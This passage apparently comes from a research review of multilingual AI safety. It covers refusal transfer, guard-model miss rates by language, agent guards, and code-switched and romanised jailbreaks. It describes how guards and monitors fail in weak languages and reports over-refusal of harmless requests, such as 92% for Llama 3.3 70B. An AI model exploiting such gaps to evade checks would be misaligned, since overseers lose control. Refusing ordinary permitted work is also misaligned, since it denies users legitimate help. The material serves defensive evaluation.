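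Harmful prompts in low-resource languages still scored lower than their high-resource equivalents. Suppose a model refuses at a score of 6, and harmful prompts average 10 in English and 4 in Swahili, while harmless ones average 0 in both. The harmful Swahili prompts are easy to tell from the harmless ones, but most score too low to trigger a refusal. Consistent with this, the researchers had to add more of the direction in low-resource languages to get the most refusals.

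Oppong and colleagues found negative retained components for Swahili and Amharic in Qwen, where harmful prompts scored lower than safe ones on average. A weakened signal would explain a small positive component, but not a negative one. The choice of layer is probably not responsible either, since the two teams measured Qwen at neighbouring layers.

The safe prompts are a more likely cause. PolyRefuse contains the same harmless prompts translated into every language. Oppong and colleagues took their safe English prompts from one dataset, their safe Twi prompts from a collection of English–Twi translations, and the rest from two other datasets. Subtracting safe Twi from harmful Twi cancels the effect of the language only if the two sets are otherwise alike. If they also differ in topic, length or style, the result mixes those differences with harm, and the mixture varies by language. The low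 percentages therefore probably understate how much transfers.

PolyRefuse's 85% figure, by contrast, may overstate how well the models recognise harm itself. The dataset's harmful and harmless prompts come from different English collections, so a direction could partly reflect differences in style that survive translation into every language.

Measuring a language in which refusals work would help show whether 27% is low or about what the method gives for such a language. Oppong and colleagues argue that no suitable comparison language exists for models of this size, but in tests by Wang and colleagues, Llama complied with only 3.5% of harmful prompts in German and 10% in Thai. Measuring German and Thai with equally mismatched safe prompts would provide the comparison.

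### From internal states to answers

The retained component describes a model's internal state, so it can't show how often the model refuses. To check behaviour, Oppong and colleagues calculated the probability that a model would reply with one of a list of standard refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or the Swahili "Samahani". This probability averaged about 1%. For literal prompts, it was 3.6% in Hausa and 0.2% in Swahili, although Swahili had the highest retained component in any model.

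That measure probably misses many refusals. Llama answered the Swahili request about a fake bank account by saying it couldn't open bank accounts, and the native-speaking reviewers counted this as safe. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* used different prompts and had a language model judge whole answers. Llama refused 39% of harmful requests in Swahili and 10% in Amharic, so the two languages rank in the same order as they do by retained components.

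Recognising harm is sometimes not enough to produce a refusal. That paper trained a small classifier on the models' internal states, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language, and added the direction whenever the classifier flagged a prompt. For Amharic in Qwen, the classifier flagged 84% of harmful prompts, but 52% of all harmful prompts were flagged and still not refused after the direction was added. In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were prompts the classifier had missed. A low refusal rate can therefore have different causes in different models.

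All these models have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Larger models may connect languages better. Outsiders can't run these tests on commercial models because the developers don't give access to internal states.

### Why some languages connect better

An older experiment suggests that safety training itself creates much of the gap. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, before and after safety training. Before training, its rate of harmful responses was 77.4% in high-resource languages and 80.4% in low-resource ones. In the official chat version, the rates were 35.6% and 57.0%, so the gap had grown from 3 percentage points to 21.

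Llama 2's developers didn't disclose the languages of their safety data, so English examples might have caused the gap between languages. Shen and colleagues therefore trained the base model on a balanced set of safety data translated into five high-resource and five low-resource languages. Training on example answers cut the rate of harmful responses by 20 points in the high-resource languages and by about 10 in the low-resource ones.

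Preference training, which rewards the model for answers like those that people preferred, did worse. It cut the rate by about 11 points in high-resource languages and 2 in low-resource ones. The separate model that assigned the rewards picked the better answer 63% of the time in high-resource languages but 49% in low-resource ones, so its feedback in languages such as Hausa or Igbo was close to random.

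Shen and colleagues attribute the gap between languages to pretraining, the earlier stage when a model learns language from huge amounts of text. If a model has barely learned Igbo, it can learn little from safety examples in Igbo. Their direct test only weakly supports this explanation. After the same safety training, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining was 2.4 points less harmful in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap stayed the same. Poor machine translation of the training data could also have made safety training less effective in low-resource languages.

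In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) identified individual units that contributed to refusals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and traced the links between them across layers. In the unmodified models, languages that shared more of these links with English were safer. When the team disabled the shared links in Qwen3, the attack success rate outside English rose from 33% to 92%. Disabling the same number of random links had almost no effect.

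This is good evidence that other languages rely on safety mechanisms they share with English. Those mechanisms are still only roughly mapped, though. Disabling all the safety links, including the shared ones, raised the rate to 83%, which is less than disabling the shared links alone did.

Safety learned in English may reach a language more easily if that language resembles a well-resourced one. Belarusian is close to Russian in vocabulary, grammar and script, and it did far better than Bashkir or Tajik in Ivanova's test. But Tajik did worse than Belarusian despite being close to Persian, in which even the smaller Qwen2.5 7B refused 67% of harmful requests. Tajik uses the Cyrillic alphabet and Persian uses the Arabic one, so a related language may help little when the written words look different. Three languages are too few to establish this.

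Transfer also varies by subject. Peng and Søgaard (2024), in *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs*, took 4,397 concepts with names in seven languages and learned a mapping from a model's internal states for each language to its internal states for English. They then checked how often a new concept landed nearest to its English counterpart. Abstract concepts such as happiness matched better than physical ones such as vehicle in all 24 main comparisons (four models, six languages). In Llama 2 13B, French scored 63% for abstract concepts and 50% for physical ones.

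The likely reason is that the models were trained on more examples of the abstract words, which appeared more than three times as often on average in English Wikipedia. Language mattered much more than the kind of concept. For Thai, the same model matched only about 2% of either kind.

Zhang and colleagues, whose equation separated the effects of prompts, models and languages, found a similar pattern in safety. Prompts that were unusually hard in one language clustered in physical categories such as theft and weapons. Severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme cases. If word frequency is the underlying cause, safeguards should be weakest for harms with rare names, such as particular drugs or weapon parts, in languages with little text. Neither study held word frequency constant, so this remains a guess.

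## Do input and output classifiers miss harm in the same languages?

Input and output classifiers largely miss harm in the same languages. Most of the guard models that researchers have tested are worst at telling harmful text from harmless text in the same few languages, and if a guard does poorly on prompts in a language, it usually does poorly on responses in that language too. In those languages, some guards let more harm through, while others block far more harmless text.

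### From a score to a block

Many guard models are language models that developers have retrained to answer with one word, "safe" or "unsafe". The probability the model assigns to "unsafe" serves as a score. The operator picks a threshold, often 0.5, and blocks every message that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also blocks more harmless messages.

A single threshold works badly when a guard's scores shift between languages. Suppose harmful messages score about 0.8 in English and harmless ones about 0.2. If the same messages score 0.4 and 0.1 in a second language, a threshold of 0.5 misses all the harmful ones. If they score 0.9 and 0.6 in a third, it blocks the harmless ones too. The scores still separate harmful from harmless messages in both languages, so a threshold of 0.25 in the second and 0.75 in the third would fix the problem. In a fourth language, where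 both kinds of message score about 0.5, no threshold would separate them.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports a similar result for an open toxicity classifier tested on hateful and harmless statements. The classifier's typical score for a harmless statement was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 54% of the hateful statements in French and 25% in Portuguese, and wrongly flagged 42% of the harmless ones in French and 58% in Portuguese.

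To find out whether a better threshold would help, researchers measure how well a guard ranks harmful messages above harmless ones. One measure is the *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. With ten messages of each kind there are 100 pairs, and an AUC of 0.80 means the harmful message scores higher in 80 of them. Random guessing gives 0.50. The toxicity classifier's AUC was 0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese, so separate thresholds would mostly have traded missed harmful messages for false alarms, or the reverse.

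The other common measure is the *AUPRC* (area under the precision–recall curve). Recall is the share of harmful messages that the guard flags, so it is 100% minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision. The AUPRC is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect guard scores 100, and one that guesses at random scores about the percentage of harmful messages in the test, so 58 is a poor result on a test where 58% of the messages are harmful.

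Guard models often err towards "safe" even in English. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that most of the guards it tested missed harmful text more often than they flagged safe text. On WildGuard's English test set, Meta's Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of harmful prompts and 36% of harmful responses, and wrongly flagged about 4% of safe prompts and 4% of safe responses. If a guard's harm scores are slightly lower in another language, it will miss even more harmful text.

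### Seven Southeast Asian languages

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison of prompts and responses. It covers English and seven Southeast Asian languages: Indonesian, Malay, Thai, Vietnamese, Tagalog, Tamil and Burmese. Fifty native speakers of those seven languages, who had passed a trial round, wrote, edited or labelled its 13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses.

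The general set consists of 600 prompt–response pairs from three English safety datasets. Google Translate produced a first draft in each language, and the native speakers edited every item to sound natural without changing its meaning. For the second set, they chose local topics, such as festivals and public figures, and wrote a safe and a harmful prompt about each in English and in their own language. The prompts in the third set are requests for content that encourages things people shouldn't do in a particular country. Four annotators labelled each of those prompts and responses, and items without a majority were labelled "sensitive".

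The paper reports 20 models, but its results cover 24 systems: 11 purpose-built guards, nine general language models instructed to act as guards, and four commercial services. Average AUPRC was lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English, by 5.4 to 6.1 points for prompts, depending on the set, and by 5.7 to 5.8 points for responses.

Llama Guard 4, a later version of Meta's guard, fell further. On the general set, its AUPRC dropped from 92.6 in English to an average of 84.6 for prompts, and from 88.1 to 77.2 for responses. For prompts, it scored 91.0 in Vietnamese, close to its English score, but only 76.2 in Tamil and 75.4 in Burmese. For responses, it scored 65.3 in Tamil and 65.5 in Burmese, again far below the other languages except Tagalog, at 75.1. Tamil and Burmese also had the weakest results in the benchmark as a whole.

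The table gives miss rates on the general set, meaning the share of harmful items that get through at the threshold in use. AUPRC doesn't measure this, so the miss rates are calculated from the label counts, the false positive rates (the share of safe items that a guard flags) and the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall at one threshold.

| Guard | Prompts missed: English | Tamil | Burmese | Responses missed: English | Tamil | Burmese |
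|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 21% | 31% | 43% | 27% | 35% | 56% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 30% | 24% | 35% | 33% | 43% | 67% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 43% | 59% | 79% | 47% | 52% | 72% |
| PolyGuard-Ministral 8B | 8% | 19% | 24% | 8% | 24% | 22% |
| Google Model Armor | 50% | 62% | 75% | 65% | 64% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3% | 4% | 3% | 5% | 7% | 6% |

The first five systems miss more harm in Burmese than in English, in both inputs and outputs. Llama Guard 4 misses about a third of harmful responses in English and two-thirds in Burmese. Google's service returns one of four levels, which the researchers converted to numbers, so its miss rates depend partly on that conversion.

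Miss rates alone can mislead. Llama Guard 4 missed fewer harmful prompts in Tamil than in English, but only because it flagged so much, with a false positive rate of 45% in Tamil and 9% in English. It missed more harmful responses in Tamil than in English. Gemma 3, a general model instructed to act as a guard, missed almost nothing in any language, but it flagged 44% of safe prompts in English and 71% in Burmese, which would make a Burmese chatbot close to unusable.

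Some misses occur because the classifier's threshold is too high. The small ShieldGemma 2B caught only about 4% of harmful Burmese prompts, but its AUPRC for Burmese was 74, well above the 58 expected from guessing. It scored many harmful prompts higher than safe ones, but nearly all the harmful prompts still fell below the threshold. Tasawong and colleagues found that the larger ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 got their best F1 scores at a threshold of around 0.1, not the usual 0.5. That result pools the languages, so it doesn't show the best threshold for Burmese.

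Adjusting a guard's threshold doesn't help if its scores don't rank harmful prompts above safe ones. OpenAI's moderation service for developers flagged none of the benchmark's 600 general Burmese prompts, of which 349 (58.2%) are harmful. Its AUPRC was 58.3, about what random scores would achieve, so the service's scores contained almost no information about whether a Burmese prompt was harmful.

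The average AUPRC for prompts was about 36 points lower on the third set, which covers local taboos, than on the general set, both in English and in the Southeast Asian languages. This drop may overstate how much culture matters compared with language, because much of it may come from the mix of labels. Only about 22% of the prompts in the third set count as harmful, against 58% in the general set, so the score for guessing also falls by about 36 points. Comparing English with the other languages within each set is sounder, because the mix of labels is the same.

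### Larger guards and the languages they leave behind

Sabadin and colleagues tested whether a bigger guard solves the problem, using five open systems in eleven languages: a list of offensive words, the toxicity classifier described above, a small and a larger version of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard. The test cases came from HateCheck and its multilingual successor, which native-speaking experts wrote or checked.

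The researchers picked two kinds of text that are hard to tell apart by vocabulary. The first was implicit hate, meaning hateful statements with no slurs, swearing or open insults. The second was harmless text that resembles hate, such as a message that quotes a hateful remark in order to condemn it. Each language had about 140 cases of implicit hate and 900 harmless cases, though in most languages the researchers ran the guard models on only a sample of the harmless ones.

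Each system's AUC was compared with the *balanced accuracy* of individual native speakers who had labelled the same cases. Balanced accuracy is the average of two figures, the share of hateful cases a person labelled correctly and the share of harmless cases they labelled correctly. The comparison slightly favours the systems, because a person is scored on a single yes-or-no answer for each case, while AUC measures how well a system ranks all the cases.

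| Language | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard 7B | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Polish | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| French | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Romanised Hindi | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The average AUC across nine of the languages rose from 0.65 for the small guard to 0.81 for each of the larger ones. AUC hardly changed in Arabic and romanised Hindi, even though PolyGuard's training languages include Arabic and Hindi. The larger guards therefore have a wider gap between their best and worst languages than the small one.

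The native speakers' results rule out unreadable cases as the explanation for Arabic and Hindi. Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 scored reliably below the human standard. Three of the four exceptions were the guard models in French, where the human standard was low because annotators labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless cases as hateful.

At their working thresholds, the two larger guards made different errors. The larger Qwen3Guard missed 9% to 24% of implicit hate in the nine stronger languages, 63% in Arabic and 77% in romanised Hindi. PolyGuard flagged much more of both the hateful and the harmless cases. Its miss rates were highest in romanised Hindi (40%) and Arabic (16%), and it also flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic cases, its highest rate of wrongful flags in any language.

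All three guard models flagged fewer harmless cases in romanised Hindi than in any other language. Reporting only false positives would therefore have made them look good in Hindi and hidden the hateful cases they missed. The toxicity classifier missed only 19% of the hateful Hindi cases, so not every system fails on romanised text.

The experiment has several limits. It tested the guards on hateful statements, but their developers built them to judge requests to a chatbot. The guards received each statement as a user's prompt, so the results don't directly measure how output classifiers perform. None of the eleven languages is low-resource in the usual sense. The hateful cases came from only about 20 sentence templates per language, so a few odd templates could shift a language's result.

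With so many languages, some gap between the best and worst will appear by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if ten languages each had a true error rate of 10% and 100 test cases, the expected gap would be 9.2 percentage points. The larger Qwen3Guard's miss rates on implicit hate differed by 69 points between English and romanised Hindi, much more than the roughly 24 points that chance alone would produce.

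All three researchers also have a commercial interest. Sabadin and Harding co-founded Tuteliq, which develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online, and Kingston advises it. In their paper, they argue for detecting harm by what a message does instead of by its wording, which is the kind of system Tuteliq builds. They didn't test any Tuteliq product, and they released their code and the result for every test case, so others can check the numbers. Readers can accept the failure in Arabic and romanised Hindi without accepting the argument about behaviour.

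### Do different guards share their weak languages?

In the Southeast Asian benchmark, most guards were weakest in Burmese, even though they came from different companies. Of the 22 systems with results by language on the general prompts, 19 had their lowest AUPRC in Burmese. On responses, Burmese was lowest or joint lowest for 13 of 18 systems. The exceptions included X-Guard, which ranked prompts worst in Tagalog, and the commercial service LakeraGuard, which did worst in Vietnamese.

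*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) reports a smaller test with the same result for Swahili. It compared Qwen Guard and Gemma Guard with human labels on responses to 50 harmful prompts in each of four languages. Both guards agreed with the humans most often in Korean (100% and 88%) and least often in Swahili (70% and 64%). The humans read every response in Korean translation, so translation errors may explain some of the disagreement in Swahili. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) looked at African languages more broadly and found that every family of guards it tested did best in English.

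Shared training data is a plausible reason for these shared weaknesses. Meta fine-tuned the original *Llama Guard* (2023) entirely on English examples and gave no assurance about other languages. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta built Llama Guard 3 from the same English data, plus prompts and responses in other languages. When Meta tested the guard on responses, it missed 7% of harmful ones in English and about 20% in the other languages combined. Its false positive rate was also slightly lower outside English, so it was less likely to flag responses there, harmful or not, as expected from a shift in scores.

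Independent tests found that the same guard missed more harm in both prompts and responses. In *SingGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3 missed 42% of harmful prompts on one multilingual test set and 71% on another, and 43% and 36% of harmful responses on two response sets. At least 95% of what it flagged was harmful, so a developer who looked only at precision would not have noticed how much it missed.

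Newer versions of a classifier don't always perform better. On the test set from *CultureGuard* (2025), Llama Guard 4 had a lower average F1 score across languages than Llama Guard 3 on both prompts (67 against 72) and responses (58 against 61). It also did worse than Llama Guard 3 on both prompts and responses in the Southeast Asian general set.

A guard trained on the languages it will cover can avoid much of the gap in languages that English-based systems handle badly, at least on its own project's tests. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports average F1 scores of 0.880 for prompts and 0.885 for responses across 11 languages, with little variation between them. A test from outside the project would be more convincing.

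The newest evidence concerns *agent guards*, which check each action an AI agent is about to take, such as sending an email or paying a bill. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) ran 19 guards on 1,220 labelled actions. They translated the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic but left the agent's record of its work and the action unchanged, so any consistent change in a guard's verdicts had to come from the language of the request.

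When the request was in Amharic instead of English, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B missed 7.4 percentage points more attacks, while the larger Nemotron 3.5 30B blocked 5.0 points more harmless actions. Every clear rise in missed attacks occurred in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters, though some guards of that size also blocked more. The purpose-built agent guards were the least stable. One of them, ShieldAgent, changed 12% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili, compared with under 2% when the researchers changed only the spacing of the English text.

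The strongest general models' verdicts barely changed, but that doesn't prove the models read Amharic well. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the request, so it was judging the action from the rest of the record. Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts were also steady in German, French and Turkish, but the researchers didn't test it on Swahili or Amharic.

### The same guard on both sides

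Developers commonly use one system to check both inputs and outputs, as Microsoft does on Azure. OpenAI also lets its customers request moderation scores for a prompt and the generated answer in a single call. The output check has an advantage in any language because it covers the model's answer, which may be more openly harmful than the request. But if the system handles Thai poorly, both checks will be weak in Thai.

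Meta measured how much Llama Guard 3 reduced *violations* (unsafe answers that reach the user) in eight languages when it filtered the inputs to Meta's largest Llama 3 model, the outputs, or both. Each figure is the reduction compared with using no guard.

| Language | Input check only | Output check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 76% | 75% | 86% |
| German | 57% | 60% | 77% |
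| Hindi | 54% | 54% | 71% |
| Spanish | 41% | 50% | 60% |
| Thai | 43% | 39% | 51% |
| Italian | 34% | 34% | 48% |

Adding the output check reduced missed violations in every language, but by different amounts. In English, the input check missed 24% of violations, and adding the output check reduced that to 14%, so the output check caught about 42% of what the input check had missed. In Thai, the share missed fell only from 57% to 49%, so the output check caught about 14% of what the input check had missed. Data volume doesn't fully explain the order of the languages, since Italian has far more data than Thai but had the smallest total reduction.

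The figures are from 2024 and cover no low-resource language. Because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives only relative reductions, they don't show how many unsafe answers remained in each language. They are still useful to anyone who can run only one check, because checking the output cut violations about as much as checking the input and caused far fewer new refusals of harmless requests. In Thai, such refusals rose by 8% with the output check and 37% with the input check.

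Llama Guard 3 performed similarly on the Southeast Asian benchmark. Among pairs where both the prompt and the response were harmful, it missed the prompt in 29%. It missed only the prompt in 4% of these pairs and missed both in 25%, so checking the response caught about one in seven of the pairs that the prompt check had missed. These figures pool all the languages, including English. The result for Burmese alone is probably worse, given the miss rates above.

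The overlap may arise partly because the output check also processes the prompt. When Tasawong and colleagues removed the prompt from its input, the share of harmful prompt-response pairs in which the guard caught the prompt but missed the response rose from 16% to 26%. Evidently, the guard is more likely to flag a response when it also detects harm in the prompt. If it can't detect the harm in a Burmese prompt, the output check can't use the prompt to help identify a harmful response.

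An operator could put a different guard on the output. The guards' shared weakness in Burmese suggests that switching guards is not enough, but their errors at their usual thresholds do differ. Gemma 3 would catch most of the harmful Burmese responses that Llama Guard 3 misses, but it would also flag 46% of safe Burmese responses. PolyGuard-Ministral is more workable on these figures, since it misses 22% of the harmful responses and flags 25% of the safe ones.

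### Classifiers in commercial services

Meta's table is more informative than what developers usually publish. Few results by language are available for the classifiers that protect the leading commercial chatbots, and the multilingual figures in Anthropic's 2026 system card exclude its classifiers.

OpenAI's *Upgrading the moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* reports that the moderation model it offers to developers improved on the previous one by 42% in an internal test of 40 languages, with gains in 98% of them. For low-resource languages such as Khmer and Swati, the improvement was 70%. These gains are relative, so a score that rises from 10 to 17 has improved by 70% but may still be very poor.

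Outside testing suggests that the starting point matters. Tasawong and colleagues cite that 2024 upgrade as the version they tested, and it flagged no Burmese prompts. Calculated as in the first table, it missed about 46% of harmful prompts in English and 88% in Tamil. It ranked prompts much better in Indonesian and Vietnamese, with an AUPRC of about 86, compared with 88 in English.

Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety started lower and dropped less, with an AUPRC of 80 in English and 69 in Burmese. Microsoft does not list any of the seven Southeast Asian languages as tested. Google Model Armor's AUPRC fell from 79 to 65.

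Companies define harm differently, so some of the benchmark's harmful prompts may fall outside what a service is meant to catch. That could explain why the commercial services miss so much in English, but not why they miss even more in Tamil and Burmese, where the prompts make the same requests.

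## What happens when a message mixes languages or scripts?

Mixed text weakens safeguards in most tests, but by very different amounts. Swapping some words into another language has little effect on most of the newer models tested. Writing a language in Latin letters can double the share of harmful prompts that a guard misses. Models also misunderstand mixed text more often, which can look like a change in safety in an evaluation.

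Hundreds of millions of bilingual speakers type in a mix of Hindi and English by default, according to *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026). *The Invisible Gap* (2026) cites a collection of patients' WhatsApp messages in which 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were in Latin letters. Yet developers usually build safety datasets one language at a time, and a mixed message like "Kal meeting hai" fits neither the Hindi dataset nor the English one.

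### What the model receives

Before a model or guard processes a message, a *tokenizer* splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. When a message switches between languages (code-switching), each word may produce familiar tokens, but the combination is rare in training data. A guard may have trained on harmful requests, some in Hindi and others in English, but never on one with a Hindi verb and an English object.

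Romanisation changes nearly every token. Hindi has no standard Latin spelling, so the word for "no" can appear as "nahi", "nahin" or "nhi", and each spelling may produce different tokens. Romanisation also changes the number of tokens. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) compared the same texts in native and Latin script. On the tokenizer OpenAI built for GPT-4, the romanised versions needed 0.25 to 0.53 times as many tokens. On the tokenizer of Sarvam-1, an Indian model, they needed 1.55 to 1.86 times as many in nine languages. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports an extreme case in Tamil, which took 2.3 tokens per word in its own script and 6.0 in Latin letters. Text with fewer tokens takes less computation to process, but that doesn't mean the model understands it, since the model may have learned those tokens mainly from English.

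A dialect or creole can share a script with the standard language but use different words. *LionGuard* (2024), which presents a content filter for Singapore, gives an example from Singlish, an English-based creole, in which "chionging" adds an English ending to a Chinese verb for "rush". A Singlish slur for Indian nationals comes from the abbreviation of a trade agreement, so a filter trained on standard English would probably treat it as a harmless acronym. In *Lost in Localization* (2025), Amazon's Bedrock guardrail had an F1 score of 71 for hateful Singlish but only 30 for insults and 27 for self-harm. Commercial filters also miss a lot of harm in standard English, so Singlish may not be the only reason for the low scores.

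### Attacks that mix many languages

*Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2024) tested three commercial and seven open models on mixed-language versions of the 315 MultiJail prompts. Each prompt combined up to ten languages, with an average of about eight. GPT-4o graded each response on whether it contained harmful content, whether it contained a refusal, and whether the model had understood the request. The table shows the results for six of the models.

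| Model | Harmful: English | Harmful: Javanese | Harmful: mixed | Understood: English | Understood: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 19% | 30% | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 21% | 26% | 89% | 67% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1% | 9% | 3% | 95% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16% | 29% | 34% | 97% | 78% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 20% | 41% | 47% | 90% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 37% | 43% | 91% | 70% |

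The paper's main claim is that mixed prompts produced 46.7% more successful attacks than standard English ones. This is hard to reconcile with its table, where the average success rate more than doubles, from 14% to 30%. The 46.7% figure also matches the success rate of mixed-prompt attacks on Qwen (46.74%), so it may be a mistake.

Most of the increase comes from using a language other than English, and less from mixing languages. Prompts written only in Javanese succeeded 26% of the time on average, about 4 points below the mixed prompts. Claude 3 Sonnet gave harmful answers less often to mixed prompts than to Javanese ones. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Claude's training data included the English originals, most of which came from Anthropic's red-team collection.

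The absolute rates should be treated with caution because the grader was strict. It found refusals in 99% of GPT-4o's English responses and harmful content in 14%, so it must have counted at least 12% as both. Deng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 responded unsafely to fewer than 1% of the same English prompts. Comparing languages within the table is safer than relying on any single figure.

Yoo and colleagues then varied the languages in prompts to GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. The attack success rate rose with the number of languages. When the number was fixed at six, the rate rose as lower-resource languages replaced higher-resource ones. Prompts in two languages also drew more harmful answers than prompts in one. The two-language result matters most for ordinary users, because hardly anyone writes to a chatbot in eight languages at once.

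*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026), a short review of evidence, reports a much larger effect, with attack success rising from about 9% in English to 69% in code-switched text and above 90% in some Arabic and Hindi cases. The figures come from an earlier study of three small open models, *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025).

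The rise from 9% to 69% was for only one of the models, Phi 4B. On the same questions, Llama 3.1 8B went from 28% to 49% and Mistral 7B from 18% to 72%. The rates above 90% are Llama's on a separate set of questions about local cultures, and it had already failed on 77% of the Arabic-culture questions and 80% of the Hindi-culture ones in English. GPT-4o was the only judge. The published examples invite prejudiced claims about groups such as immigrants, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models respond to requests for help with a crime.

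To explain the failures, Banerjee and colleagues estimated how strongly each word influenced a model's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one English question, "destruction" scored 0.92. In the mixed version, the Hindi equivalent "nuksan" scored 0.33, and the model gave a prejudiced answer that it had declined to give in English. The researchers call this change *saliency drift*. Drift was small where the model's behaviour stayed the same, which supports a link between drift and the failures. The scores don't show whether the model overlooked the Hindi word or understood it poorly.

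### Two-language messages and newer models

Tests of newer models mostly find smaller effects. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) translated parts of prompts into Spanish or Chinese, and GPT-5.4 mini refused 97.4% to 99.5% of the time in every arrangement. The arrangement mattered more for some other models, with an estimated effect of up to 13.7 percentage points for a Mistral model in Spanish.

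*SpeechJBB* (2026) tested spoken requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to 2.7% of requests in a single language, 2.6% of those that mixed English with another language, and 7.9% of those that mixed two languages other than English. Off-topic answers rose only from 0.2% to 1.5% in the last group. As refusals fell, harmful answers therefore replaced most of them, so Gemini probably understood the requests.

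*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test. It uses 2,049 Bangla prompts in three forms: Bangla script, Latin letters, and Bangla with about 40% of the words replaced by English, Hindi or Urdu. Six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4, responded appropriately to 78.3% of the unsafe prompts in Bangla script and 77.0% in the mixed-language form. None of these studies covers the strongest current models, which may do better.

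Messages written by people are a useful check on these machine-made mixtures. In *Going PLACES* (2026), participants in the Global South wrote code-switched prompts for image generators. For 2.13% of all the prompts, Google's guard model ShieldGemma flagged the English translation but passed the original. It flagged fewer than 10% of the translations overall, so code-switching hid more than a fifth of the prompts it would otherwise have caught.

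### Romanised text

Two studies of romanised text appear to contradict each other, mainly because they counted different things. *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) found that attacks succeeded less often in Latin letters, whereas Kabir and colleagues found that guards missed more.

*IndicJR* covers 12 South Asian languages, 12 models and 45,216 prompts. Its scoring is *judge-free*, meaning that it uses fixed rules instead of an LLM judge. On the main track, a model must return a short structured record stating whether it refuses, complies or abstains, which a program then reads. On a smaller free-text track, the program searches ordinary answers for refusal phrases in each language. The scores are therefore repeatable and don't depend on a judge trained mostly on English.

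On the structured track, the average attack success rate was 75.5% in native scripts, 41.6% in Latin letters and 48.8% when the two alternated by line. The rate was lower in Latin letters than in native script for all 12 languages, with the largest drop in Urdu (from 80% to 37%) and the smallest in Tamil (from 68% to 45%). The drop varied more between models; it was 9 points for GPT-4o and 64 for Gemma 2.

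This doesn't mean that romanised requests are safer. The attacks wrapped manipulative instructions around harmless tasks based on Wikipedia text, so a "success" meant that the model complied, not that it produced anything dangerous. The rules counted a garbled record as an abstention, so confusion lowered the success rate. The comparison of scripts also left out the benchmark's directly harmful requests. On the free-text track, models failed to refuse 12% to 21% of those, but each model received only 60.

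Pattnayak and Chowdhuri attribute the fall to how tokenizers split the text, but the correlations they report are weak, at around 0.3. Sarvam-1 doesn't fit the explanation well. Its tokenizer makes romanised text much longer, yet its success rate stayed almost the same. However, the model rarely produced a valid record in any script.

The over-refusal results are more useful. On the structured track, GPT-4o refused 65% of harmless requests that carried no attack, and Llama 3.3 70B refused 92%. In free text, nine of the 12 models refused none of them. The answer format caused most of the refusals, so a structured test is a poor guide to how often a chatbot refuses an ordinary question in Hindi.

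Kabir and colleagues used prompts that were harmful or offensive in themselves. The table shows the share of these prompts that each system labelled safe.

| System | Bangla script | Code-switched | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six general models, average | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |

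This is the independent test of IndicGuard that was missing earlier. IndicGuard missed nearly a third of unsafe prompts in Bangla script and nearly two-thirds in Latin letters. Llama Guard 3 missed fewer when the prompts were romanised, but miss rates don't show whether it recognised more of the harm or just flagged more text of every kind.

Software produced the romanised and code-switched versions, and no Bangla speaker checked them, so some of the added misses may come from unnatural spellings. This concern is realistic because *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports that its own Arabizi conversions were less natural than its other test items.

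### Failing to understand and failing to refuse

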